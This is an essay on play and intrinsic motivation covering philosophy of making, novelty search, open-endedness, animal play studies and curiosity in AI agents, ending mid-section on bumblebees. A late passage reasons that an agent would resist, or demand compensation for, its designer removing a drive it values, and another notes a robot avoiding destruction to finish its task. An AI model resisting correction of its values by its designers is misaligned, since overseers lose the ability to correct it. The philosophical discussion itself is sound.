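No similar pill could satisfy the occupancy agent, because it values a varied course of action and can't have that without acting. Its wandering is part of what it wants rather than a means to it. By contrast, if its battery were inexhaustible, it would have no reason to make trips for food, except as one more way of moving about. This agent comes closest to acting for the sake of acting, although it values a thin sort of activity, which it could carry on just as well with the twenty useless levers.

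Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, thinks that the important difference lies in how agents physically work rather than in the quantity they maximise. He holds that living agents maximise entropy, not reward, under constraints that play a reward-like role, and he means this as a claim about physics. In a living body, random fluctuations help to produce actions, whereas a digital computer has to suppress them in order to work. He concludes that simulated agents have no motivation of their own. If so, none of the simulated agents described here is really playing, but a simulated woman fetching bread isn't really working either, so his argument doesn't help to distinguish play from instrumental action.

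An agent rewarded for learning progress loses interest in whatever it has mastered, while an occupancy agent keeps varying its behaviour even in a place it knows perfectly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point to adult male songbirds, which vary their songs more when they sing alone than when they are courting. The variation is probably not just clumsiness, since the birds can sing more uniformly when courting, but they may be practising when they sing alone.

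## Making things without a target

Making something, such as a clay figure, is harder to explain than sliding or a bird singing alone, because it leaves a product behind. Making seems to be for the sake of the thing made, so a maker seems by definition to have a further end. Yet people often start making something without knowing what it will be, and then it is unclear what end they could have.

### Making and doing

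In Book 6 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates making (*poiesis*) from doing (*praxis*). Building is a kind of making because it brings into existence a house that might never have existed and that has its origin in the builder. In the next chapter, he says that making aims at an end different from itself and that doing cannot. He had already claimed in the opening lines that when an activity has a separate product, the product is by nature better than the activity. On this view, nobody could sensibly make things for the sake of making them.

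This view fits Aristotle's shipbuilder, because shipyards would close if nobody wanted ships, but it fits a sandcastle less well. Suppose the girl from the slide builds a castle below the tide line, knowing that the sea will flatten it by evening. She really is trying to make a castle, since a heap of sand would disappoint her and she mends the walls when they slip. But she has no use for the castle once it is built. Making the castle is a goal within the activity, as winning is in a game.

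The girl still has a target, since she knows roughly what a castle looks like before she fills the first bucket. Some makers start without even a rough idea of what the result will look like.

### Craft and art

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1938) argued in *The Principles of Art* that art is not a craft, because a craftsman knows beforehand what he is going to produce. *The Meaning of Craft*, an extract from the book, defines craft as "the power to produce a preconceived result" through deliberate, controlled action. A joiner decides on the size and shape of a table before he cuts any wood. He reasons back from the table to the planks and tools he will need, then works forward from the planks to the table.

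Collingwood's counterexample is a poet who makes up verses on a walk. Lines come into his head, and he alters them until he likes them. He isn't carrying out a plan, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* points out, anyone with a full specification of a poem would already have composed it. Collingwood also describes a sculptor playing about with clay who finds it turning into a little dancing man.

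He warns against making too much of this. He claims that planning isn't what makes something art, but a statue can be a work of art even if a church ordered it three feet high and in a particular stone. He also allows that perhaps only trifling works can be made without any plan, and that the greatest works always contain some craft.

Although the sculptor has no plan for the dancing man, he doesn't make it by accident. Collingwood says that he *creates* it, meaning he makes it consciously and voluntarily but not by technique. People use the word this way when they say a drunk created a disturbance. The drunk is responsible for the noise, though he may have had no plan and no purpose beyond it. Collingwood thinks that theorists who credit art to inspiration or the unconscious have overlooked this ordinary kind of action, and assume that an artist who isn't guided by technique can't be in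 control of what he makes.

Even craft depends on creation in this sense. An engineer who builds a bridge carries out a plan, but she need not have planned how to make that plan. If she did, she would have needed an earlier plan for that, and so on, so at some point she has to produce something without a specification.

First Things' *Art, Craft, Expression* reports an objection by the philosopher Roger Scruton. A building's usefulness defines what the architect is trying to do, so Collingwood would have to call architecture a craft. Scruton denies that calling it a mixture of art and craft solves the problem. His objection counts against a sharp line between art and craft, but not against the more modest claim that a maker can act deliberately before she knows what she will make, as an architect may do whenever she starts to draw.

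### An end that is not yet specified

The poet who rejects a line must have some standard for rejecting it. A maker with a target x* accepts a work x only if x = x*, much as Gershman's agent earns its reward only in the state it has chosen as its goal. The poet has a looser standard A, where A(x) = 1 if a version x will do and 0 if it won't. He can apply A to a line once he has thought of it, but he can't use A to derive the line. Similarly, people trying to remember a name can reject wrong ones without being able to produce the right one. But the right name is already fixed, whereas many different poems might have satisfied the poet.

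His standard also becomes more definite as he works, because a good second line has to suit the first. Suppose a woman at a piano makes up a tune of four notes, each one of eight pitches. There are 4,096 possible tunes at the start, 512 after she plays one note, and 64 after two. The notes she has played give her reasons for choosing the next one, though she never had a reason to aim at this tune over the others. She starts with the general end of making a tune she likes, and she makes it specific by playing.

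In Collingwood's account of the standard, an artist begins with a feeling he can't identify and can say only, "I feel … I don't know what I feel." Finding words for it makes him conscious of what it is and eases his mind. He can't choose the words to match a feeling he has already identified, because he identifies the feeling by finding the words.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ease a poet gets from writing comes from clarity about his feeling, which may even grow stronger. A drug that dissolved the feeling would also bring relief, but it would leave him no wiser about what he had felt. He might get the same clarity from somebody else's poem, because Collingwood thinks an attentive audience can make a similar discovery about itself. A poet who would be just as glad to come across such a poem was writing to understand himself, while one who would still want to write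 his own also values the writing.

Not every maker starts from a troubled feeling, and the woman at the piano may only want the notes to fit together. Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) calls this kind of fit "purposiveness without a purpose". The parts of a tulip seem to fit together as if for some end, and people can enjoy the fit without thinking of any end it serves. The phrase describes how an object appears to a viewer, not what its maker intended. But Kant also says that art must succeed as play, an occupation agreeable in itself, whereas people put up with paid handicraft for the wages.

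### Novelty search

Computer programs can also produce things without a target, and their rules show exactly what they use instead. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes one called *novelty search*. It is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes slightly altered copies of those with the best scores. The score in such algorithms usually measures how close a candidate comes to an objective.

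Such a score can steer the search away from a solution. To escape from a woven finger trap, a person must first push her fingers together, but a score that rewards pulling them apart would penalise that step. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that this problem gets worse as objectives become more ambitious, because a score based on a distant objective gives less information about which early steps lead to it.

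Novelty search scores candidates by how different their behaviour is from anything before. First, someone has to decide how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where it ended up. The program runs each candidate and records this description, then compares it with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were new in their time. The score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours, its nearest neighbours:

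ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. If ρ is above a set threshold, the behaviour enters the archive. The candidates with the highest scores then reproduce, and the program starts again with their altered copies.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 4 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A robot that stops at 9 metres is 5 and 7 metres from its neighbours and scores 6, so the program prefers to copy that one. Once the archive also contains stops at 8, 9 and 10 metres, another stop at 9 scores only 0.5. (In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances.)

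### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robots could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered each one. The objective-based program scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal when it finished. A third program assigned scores at random. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move much further away from the goal before it could reach it.

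| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search took an average of 18,274 trials to find a solution, compared with 56,334 for the objective-based program. In the hard maze, rewarding robots for finishing near the goal worked no better than choosing them at random. Robots collected in the dead ends, and any robot that started on the long way round scored worse than the ones stuck there.

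A score based on the distance left along the corridors would have guided the search correctly, but whoever wrote it would have needed to know the route already. The experiment therefore shows that an objective can be useless when nobody knows which steps lead to it. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better.

Novelty search had a similar but smaller advantage with a simulated two-legged robot. The objective-based program rewarded distance, while novelty search rewarded new behaviour, including new ways of falling over. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from the objective-based program walked 2.88 metres.

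### What novelty search still takes for granted

Novelty search has no target, but it still selects for a score, ρ, just as the other program selects for closeness to the goal. No final position keeps a high score permanently, because the score depends on the history of the search. A corner that scores high at first will score low once other robots have stopped there.

The choice of behaviour description also matters. Lehman and Stanley knew that the goal of the maze was a position, and they chose a description that suited it by recording each robot's final position. When they recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, so that robots in widely separated dead ends could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. When they divided the maze into a grid of sixteen squares and recorded only the final square, it needed more than three times as many trials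 as with exact final positions.

The program did about as well with 200 positions recorded along each robot's path as with one. It did worse after Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, because a robot could then do something new just by wandering off outside in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. The walls had provided some of the constraint on the search that a target would otherwise provide.

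Novelty search can also keep running long after it has solved a maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places, because it can't distinguish interesting differences from dull ones. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

### Breeding pictures

Stanley's research group built Picbreeder, a website where people decided what was interesting. The site showed visitors pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. They picked the ones they liked, and the site displayed altered copies. Visitors could repeat this for as long as they wanted, publish the result, or start from a picture another visitor had published. They arrived at recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars in this way.

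Stanley bred a car from a picture that looked like an alien's face, and the alien's eyes became the wheels. He hadn't been trying to breed a car, and someone who was would have had little reason to choose an alien. Brian Woolley and Stanley later gave a program finished Picbreeder images as targets and rewarded it for getting closer to them. The program mostly failed to reproduce the images, although visitors had reached them without aiming for them.

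The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a target, because it also replaced a person's judgment with a measure of resemblance. A visitor could keep a blob because it was symmetrical, while the program could keep it only if it matched the finished picture better. The visitors weren't aimless either, since, like the poet on his walk, they could tell which pictures they liked once they saw them.

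Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, give a similar example from music. Jazz and blues led to rock and roll, though nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it. But the musicians had plenty of other aims, such as pleasing a crowd or getting paid, so a history can have no overall target even if everyone in it is pursuing a goal.

### Open-endedness

Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and interesting things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise by adding an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be her error about the T-th product after she has studied the first t. The process is *novel* if, however long she has studied it, there is always a later product that she would predict less well:

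for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is *learnable* if studying more products always improves her prediction of a given later one:

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A process is open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel and learnable to her. Suppose she has seen a potter's first ten pots. Her expected error is 5 when predicting the twentieth pot and 7 when predicting the thirtieth, so the pots are becoming more novel to her. After she sees five more pots, her expected error for the twentieth falls to 3, so she is learning how the potter works.

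A television showing static fails this test. Once she has learnt how the static is distributed, no later picture is harder to predict than the others. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, she will be surprised again and again, but the old channels teach her nothing about the next one. (Hughes and colleagues also offer a definition in terms of compression, which recalls Schmidhuber's compression progress.)

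Whether something is open-ended depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them.

The definition leaves out what the system is trying to do. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, a program that learnt to beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its objective was always to win, but as it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from. The girl at the beach, by contrast, could build the same castle every summer just for pleasure, and her castles would not count as open-ended.

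### No target and no further end

Whether a maker has a target doesn't determine whether she makes things for their own sake. A man who builds a model ship from a kit knows what it will look like, and he may build it only because he likes building. A designer may doodle all morning with no idea what will come of it, and she may be doing it because a client is paying her to find a logo.

The shortcut test needs a small change for makers without a target. A friend can't tempt the sculptor with a finished dancing man, because the sculptor didn't want one until it appeared under his fingers. The friend can instead offer a figure that the sculptor will like as much as whatever he would have made. If the sculptor only wants an ornament, he has no reason to refuse. He might refuse because he wants to own something he made himself, so the friend could add that any clay he models has to go back in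 the tub at the end of the day. If he models it anyway, he probably isn't doing it to have the figure. Giving up wouldn't show that he wanted only an ornament, because he may, like Setiya's composer, value the work only when something will come of it.

If a programmer took a shortcut and added a robot that stopped somewhere new, novelty search would score it exactly as if the program had bred it. The search is therefore only a means to new behaviour. The robots themselves don't pursue novelty. They only steer by their sensors, and the program copies a robot's neural network because its behaviour was new.

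In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi draw a related distinction for agents built on large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. *Functionalist creativity* depends only on whether the products are new, surprising and valuable. *Ontological creativity* depends on how and why the agent makes them. They think these agents already have functionalist creativity, since the agents can combine familiar ideas and explore what a style or theory allows, but can't yet transform a whole field, because a language model predicts likely text from what people have written. This reason isn't conclusive, since they also allow that further training could push a model away from human writing, and they concede that nobody has a good test for transformation.

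Their case against ontological creativity bears more directly on motive. They argue that these agents work only on outside requests, can't refuse to respond, carry little from one job to the next, and have no intentions of their own. They regard curiosity rewards as a synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. Real intrinsic motivation, in their view, is an interest in the task itself, which may lead someone to change the task to make it more enjoyable. They also hold that having intentions requires consciousness, a much stricter standard than being predictable as something that pursues goals.

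Working on request doesn't settle what a maker wants, though. A potter who makes pots only to order may still love making them, and one way to find out is to see whether she finishes a pot when the customer cancels halfway through. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe agents that write a program, test it, correct it, and hand it over once it meets every requirement. An agent that always stops there behaves like a designer who stops drawing as soon as the client has a logo.

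## Whether a useful function makes play instrumental

A potter who finishes a pot after the order is cancelled gets some practice from it, whether or not she wants any. Many people think all play provides practice in this way, and that a kitten pouncing on a ball of wool is really learning to hunt. If they are right, activity that seems to be done for its own sake might be a means to an end the player has never thought about.

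Biologists can investigate whether play makes animals better at anything. Whether such a benefit would make play a means to an end is a separate question.

### Why biologists expect a benefit

Play puts young animals in danger and uses energy they could have put into growth. In Scientific American's *So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, the biologist Lynda Sharpe describes young ibex falling off cliffs and fur seal pups being snatched by sea lions while playing. Natural selection tends to eliminate habits that reduce an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, so Sharpe infers that play must have benefits that make up for the danger and lost energy. Her inference is reasonable but not certain, because a harmful habit can be a by-product of a useful one, and useless play may persist when resources are ample.

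The most popular suggestion is that play is practice. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) quotes Groos's definition of play as "instinctive activity exerted for purposes of practice or exercise, and without serious intent". This definition makes sense if practice is the function of play and the animal has some other motive. It would be contradictory if the purpose and the intent both belonged to the animal.

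### Sharpe's meerkats

Sharpe tested the idea that play-fighting trains animals to fight by studying meerkats, small mongooses that live in cooperative groups in southern Africa. They seemed ideal because few animals would have more to gain from such training. One dominant pair produces about 80 per cent of a group's pups, and a meerkat usually has to fight to become dominant.

She followed 45 wild pups from eight litters throughout their lives. According to *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007), the pups moved so fast when wrestling that she could reliably see only their tails. Each morning she crawled among the sunbathing animals and drew coloured rings on their tails with marker pens to tell who was playing.

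Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, found no sign that play-fighting improved later fighting. The meerkats that won dominance in serious fights had neither played more often when young nor been better at play-fighting than the littermates they defeated.

Play didn't seem to make meerkats friendlier either. Pups were as likely to attack each other within ten minutes of playing together as at other times. Frequent players did not babysit more or stay longer in the group, and meerkats did not tend to leave home with their favourite playmates.

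Sharpe concludes that play is unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal, which is a lot to infer from one species. She also couldn't stop wild meerkats from playing, so she could only compare pups that played more with pups that played less. If a pup learns all it can from a little play-fighting, this comparison would miss the benefit, because the pups that played less would have gained it too. Still, her results are strong evidence against the idea that extra play makes a meerkat a better fighter.

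Studies of hunting have also found no clear benefit from play. According to Scientific American, young grasshopper mice that played more were no better at catching crickets, and researchers found much the same in coyotes. Cats that grew up without toys caught mice as well as cats that had plenty.

### Where players do better

Other studies have found benefits. Young Belding's ground squirrels that play more have better balance and later raise more young in their first breeding season. Playful foals in feral herds are more likely to reach their first birthday. But a well-fed foal might both play more and survive more often, and *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* showed that extra food can make animals play more. A long-term study of brown bears controlled for the food supply and the condition of each cub and its mother, and playful cubs were still more likely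 to survive to independence.

There is also evidence that play helps with a particular adult skill. Male bottlenose dolphins in Western Australia form alliances to herd females, and juveniles play at herding, taking turns in the male and female roles. Using 32 years of records, Holmes, Krützen and colleagues found in *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* (2024) that males who had spent more time playing the male role fathered more calves as adults. Practice is a natural explanation, but stronger or better-connected young males might both play that role more often and father more calves later.

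In the University of Bristol's *Juvenile dolphins who play together are more successful adults*, senior author Stephanie King says the study supports the idea that wild animals play together to practise. "To practise" could describe either the function of play or the animals' motive. The number of calves that males later fathered is evidence about the function, but it can't show that any young dolphin was thinking about fatherhood.

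Experiments on rats come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers can prevent the rats from playing. Rats that grow up alone, or with companions drugged so that they won't play, later overreact in tense encounters by attacking or fleeing. An hour of play a day is enough to prevent this in rats that otherwise live alone. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* reports that males deprived of play mated less effectively as adults, but females did not.

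Researchers still disagree about whether play is practice for fighting. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* describes conflicting results from hamsters, meerkats, marmots and pigs. In its own study, pigs that had play-fought with many partners had fewer skin wounds after a later one-to-one contest, but most other measures of play-fighting made no clear difference. Play probably has several functions, though some kinds may have none.

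### Why not practise the real thing?

If young animals need practice, it is odd that they play instead of doing the serious activity, which would also get them food. Mallpress and Špinka use a mathematical model to show how play could be worthwhile even when it uses more energy and teaches less than the serious activity.

Their imaginary mammal lives through 200 time steps and chooses at each one what to do with its spare time. A parent helps feed it for the first 50 steps. In most versions of the model, it needs 150 units of energy at the end to breed.

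| Per time step | Foraging | Play | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Energy found | 5, with probability 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of death from predators | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of gaining a point of skill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Play uses more energy than foraging and builds less skill, but it is much safer. The risk per point of skill is 0.002 / 0.8 = 0.0025 for foraging and 0.0002 / 0.5 = 0.0004 for play, about a sixth as much. Mallpress and Špinka worked backwards from the last step to find the best choice in every situation, and in many situations that choice was play.

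The result depends on what play teaches. If play teaches foraging, the animal spends at least 5 per cent of its time playing only when play uses no more than 3 units of energy a step. If play improves the chance of breeding successfully, the animal can play that much even when play uses 12 units or more a step. The dolphins' herding games would belong to this second group.

The model calculates which behaviour selection would favour, not how an animal decides. The mammal in the model always picks whatever gives it the best chance of breeding, but this doesn't show that real animals play as a means to that end. A kitten that simply enjoyed pouncing would follow the same timetable if its enjoyment peaked at the right ages.

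### Rewards that differ from what they are for

In 2010, the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg proposed a framework that makes the difference between motive and function exact. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the *fitness* by which a designer, or natural selection, judges the agent's whole life. The *optimal reward* is

r* = the reward r, among the candidates, with the highest E[F(h) | r],

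where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, and F(h) is its fitness. The average covers all the environments in which the agent might live.

A limited agent can sometimes achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from fitness, though an agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited foresight could do no better than with a reward equal to fitness. Suppose opening a box takes effort valued at −1 and lets an agent eat food valued at 10 on the next step. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares −1 for opening with 0 for waiting, so it waits and never eats. If a designer adds a reward of 2 for opening, the agent compares 2 − 1 = 1 with 0, so it opens the box and then eats.

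Singh and his colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. When the agent opened a box that had food in it, it had to eat on the next step or the food was gone. Open boxes closed at random. Fitness was the number of meals the agent ate in its life.

In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The researchers tried many rewards, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and how far each box was open. An agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until food appeared. The best reward also rewarded the agent for having a box half open, so it spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. It already knew how to open them when food appeared, and over its life it ate more than the agent rewarded only for eating.

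The search selected this reward because it led to more meals, but the agent was not opening empty boxes in order to eat. It had never come across food, and its reward for a half-open box didn't depend on finding any. So relative to food, a half-open box had final value for the agent, even though the reward had a useful function.

However, the agent's reward depended on the state of the box, not on the agent opening it. The agent would have earned the same reward if the box had opened by itself. The simulation therefore shows that a search for useful rewards can produce an agent with an end that looks useless, but not that it produced an agent that valued an activity. To show that, the researchers would have had to include rewards for actions among the candidates.

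### The usefulness of final ends

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1992 that final ends are useful to people because a life without them would be empty and boring. But it doesn't follow that people hold these ends because they are useful.

Frankfurt thinks an end brings this benefit only to someone who really treats it as final. Suppose a retired man takes up bell-ringing because he wants something to live for. If that remains his only interest in it, he still has nothing to live for except the hope of finding something. But if he comes to love ringing, his days fill with things worth doing, such as practising and repairing the ropes. Frankfurt adds that people need worthwhile activity for its own sake, so the means to an end can also become valuable in themselves.

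In such a case, an end serves a useful function only because the person does not pursue it for that purpose. Not every function depends on this. A kitten that pounced in order to learn to hunt would presumably learn as much as one that pounced for fun. But Frankfurt's example is enough to refute the general claim that a useful function turns an end into a means.

### Minds that might not need to play

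If play and curiosity exist because they are useful, a mind that could get the same benefits in another way might have neither. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argues this about curiosity. He distinguishes the curiosity people value for its own sake from the evolved drive and from the strategy of investigating whatever is surprising. A machine that pursues difficult goals will need the strategy, because it has to learn about the world. He thinks it is a mistake to infer that the machine will also have the drive or value curiosity for its own sake.

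He makes a similar argument about survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so a capable robot will stay out of the road. But it could do so because it has worked out that being hit would ruin its plan, without any fear of death. Likewise, a machine could investigate a surprise because it expects the answer to be useful, like the woman who telephones the bakery only when the answer might change where she goes.

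The writer Gwern Branwen argues similarly about play in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He says a kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, and its genes can't carry everything an adult has learnt. A robot cat would not have this problem, because its makers could load a fully trained network into each new body, and it would need only seconds or minutes to adjust. Robots could also pool everything they experienced.

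Branwen thinks that curiosity too is useful only under certain conditions. The world has to be unpredictable enough to be worth exploring, but not so unpredictable that nothing can be learnt. The agent must also remember what it finds, be able to use it, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of exploring.

Copying spreads a skill but does not create it, so something has to explore before there is anything to copy. Branwen accepts this but denies that the exploration has to involve curiosity. Machines could learn from recordings of people or in simulations, or try random actions. A large group of robots could even assign each member a different theory of the world to follow without question, then learn from how they all fared. The group would explore even though none of its members would be curious.

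A stronger reply is that Soares has in mind an agent that plans well enough to know which surprises are worth investigating, and actual agents are more limited. Suppose investigating a surprise costs $2, and one surprise in twenty is later worth $100, but nobody can tell in advance which one. Investigating then gains $100 / 20 − $2 = $3 on average. An agent that investigates only when it can name a use for the answer will miss nearly all of this gain, while an agent that likes investigating will get it.

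Soares could answer that a capable machine would notice that investigating surprises is useful on average, and would do it as a policy without liking it. That seems right, but the machine has to become capable first. During training, it may be much like the agent that could see only one step ahead, and a curiosity drive could help it learn. The drive might not disappear when the machine no longer needed it. Soares claims only that the usefulness of drives to humans doesn't show that machines will have them, not that machines will lack anything like them.

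### Robots that play before they work

Some designers already give machines a period of play because they expect it to be useful. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), a system in which AI models write programs to control a robot. A person usually tells such a system what to do, but during play RATs proposes its own tasks, attempts them, works out what went wrong, and tries again. It saves pieces of successful programs in a library of skills.

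A model first suggests several tasks, and the system picks the one with the highest product of two numbers:

novelty × 4r(1 − r).

Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where n is the number of times the system has already tried that combination. The other number depends on r, a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. It is highest when r is 1/2 and falls to 0 when r is 0 or 1.

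A task might use a combination that the system has tried 15 times, with a success rate of 0.9, and so score 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. A completely new task that needs skills with a success rate of 0.1 scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. A third task, which the system has tried 3 times and whose skills succeed half the time, scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the system chooses that one. The formula has no term for any job that a person might give the robot later.

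After 50 rounds of play in a simulator called LIBERO-PRO, the RATs system tried 60 tasks it had not practised, each from ten starting positions. It succeeded in 43.8 per cent of trials, compared with 23.2 per cent for a simpler agent that had not played. Play accounts for less than half of this difference, because RATs is also better at carrying out tasks. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by giving each agent different libraries of skills.

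| Skills from play | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random choice of tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the formula | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Play guided by the formula added about 9 percentage points for the simpler agent and 8 for the full system. Most of the simpler agent's gain came from tasks that tested it on different objects. On tasks that tested spatial arrangements, it did better with the skills from random play. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call curiosity "essential for effective play".

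The skills also helped somewhat in other settings. In a different simulator, they raised the simpler agent's success rate from 40.3 to 49.1 per cent. These tasks included lifting something with two arms, where successes rose from 5 to 17 out of 50 even though the system had practised with only one arm. On a physical robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

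The designers clearly used play as a means. They wanted a library that would improve the robot's later work, and when the tests began they switched off the part that proposes tasks. They also took the shortcut for the simpler agent, which got its skills from the library without playing, as a modest version of Branwen's robot cat.

The designers' purpose doesn't settle what RATs itself was acting for while it played. The formula looks more like a motive for novelty and moderate difficulty than for doing well in the tests. But it scores only the choice of task, so a task would get the same score even if the system then put little effort into it. To say that RATs valued the playing, we would need evidence that it preferred carrying out the task to simply having the resulting program.

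### Whether a reflective agent would keep the drive

Suppose the agent with the boxes later learns to plan ahead. It no longer needs the extra reward of 2, since it can see that opening a full box is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The reward now also leads it to open empty boxes, losing 1 in effort each time. Even so, it is not obvious that the agent should remove its liking for opening boxes if it could.

The agent's designer, who cares only about food and effort, would remove its liking for opening boxes. But the agent still values that liking at 2, so opening an empty box is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to it. By its current values, it would lose 1 for every empty box it would otherwise have opened. It would agree to the change only if it got something better in return, such as more time to eat.

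An agent with more complicated values could look at one of its drives and reject it. A man who craves sugar might gladly take a pill to remove the craving. The same man might refuse a pill that removed his love of music, even if he was sure he would be content afterwards. Both probably have an evolutionary history, so their history can't explain the difference. He values music for its own sake, whereas the craving is only a drive he happens to have. Soares's distinction between drives and values matters for people as well as for machines. A machine that had curiosity only as a drive might drop it once it could calculate which questions were worth asking, while one that had come to value finding things out would have a reason to keep it.

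Frankfurt's argument gives a reflective agent a further reason to be careful about discarding ends. If the agent discarded every end that was no longer useful for something else, it would eventually have no ends left for anything to serve. This is a reason to keep some final ends, though not any particular one.

Learning about an activity's function also affects people differently depending on their motive. If a woman wrestles every week to get fit, and a doctor convinces her that wrestling does nothing for her fitness, she loses her reason to go. Suppose another woman wrestles because she loves it, and a biologist convinces her that people enjoy wrestling because it once trained their ancestors for fights. She will never have those fights, but she can still enjoy wrestling, so she still has her reason to go.

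## Recognising play from behaviour in animals and machines

Observers have to judge mainly from behaviour whether an animal or a machine is playing. A woman who wrestles because she loves it can say so, but a kitten can't explain why it pounces on wool, and a language model can produce the sentence "this is fun" whether or not it is having fun.

### Burghardt's five criteria

People usually recognise play in a dog because the dog acts, and seems to feel, the way people do when they play. Burghardt points out that play is much harder to recognise in turtles, fish and insects. He therefore set out five criteria, and thinks observers can confidently call a behaviour play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect.

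First, the behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs, so some part of it does nothing to help the animal survive at the time. This excludes a cat stalking a mouse to eat, but not play that trains a kitten for later hunts, because only present usefulness counts.

Second, the behaviour is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake. This excludes reflexes and anything an animal does only under compulsion.

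Third, the behaviour differs from its serious version. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, it may appear unusually early in life, or the animal may change its order or target. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington grabbed old shoes and drink cans and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, but didn't try to eat them. A failed hunt does not meet this criterion, because a lion that misses a zebra was still trying to catch it.

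Fourth, the animal repeats the behaviour in a similar but not rigidly fixed form. This excludes one-off accidents and the mechanical pacing of some caged animals. Fifth, the animal begins when it is adequately fed, healthy, and free from serious stress and strong competing drives, such as the urge to flee. This excludes behaviour caused by distress, although Burghardt thinks mild stress, including boredom, may encourage play. The calves that bucked and jumped after sixteen hours without milk suggest that an animal can miss a meal and still be "adequately fed".

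The second criterion comes closest to testing motive, but the word "or" weakens it, because a behaviour can meet it just by being voluntary. The boy who went down the slide ten times for his aunt's sticker did so voluntarily, and an observer might not have been able to tell his motive from his sister's. Burghardt's one-sentence summary of the criteria requires only that the animal starts voluntarily, because pleasure is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish. He also says the criteria cover gourmet cooking and a baby's learning to walk, though a cook may want dinner and a baby may want to reach her mother. A behaviour that meets all five criteria is a good candidate for play, but identifying the animal's motive takes further tests.

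### Bumblebees and wooden balls

Researchers who had taught bumblebees to roll balls for food noticed that the bees also rolled balls left in the tunnel outside the nest, where they got no food for it and had room to walk past. Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this behaviour met Burghardt's criteria in *Do bumble bees play?*

In their first experiment, 45 tagged bees from one colony could walk from the nest along a clear path to unlimited sugar water and pollen. The researchers stuck nine wooden balls, 15 millimetres across, to the floor on one side of the path and placed nine loose ones on the other. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days. To exclude accidental bumps, they counted a roll only if a bee had approached the ball facing it, held on to it, and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds.

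The researchers counted 910 ball rolls. Some bees rolled a ball only once, while one did so 117 times. After finding the food, 37 of the 45 bees rolled balls on at least one further day.

| Visits to each area | Fixed balls | Loose balls |
|---|---|---|
| Before a bee's first roll | 99 | 118 |
| After a bee's first roll | 952 | 1,467 |

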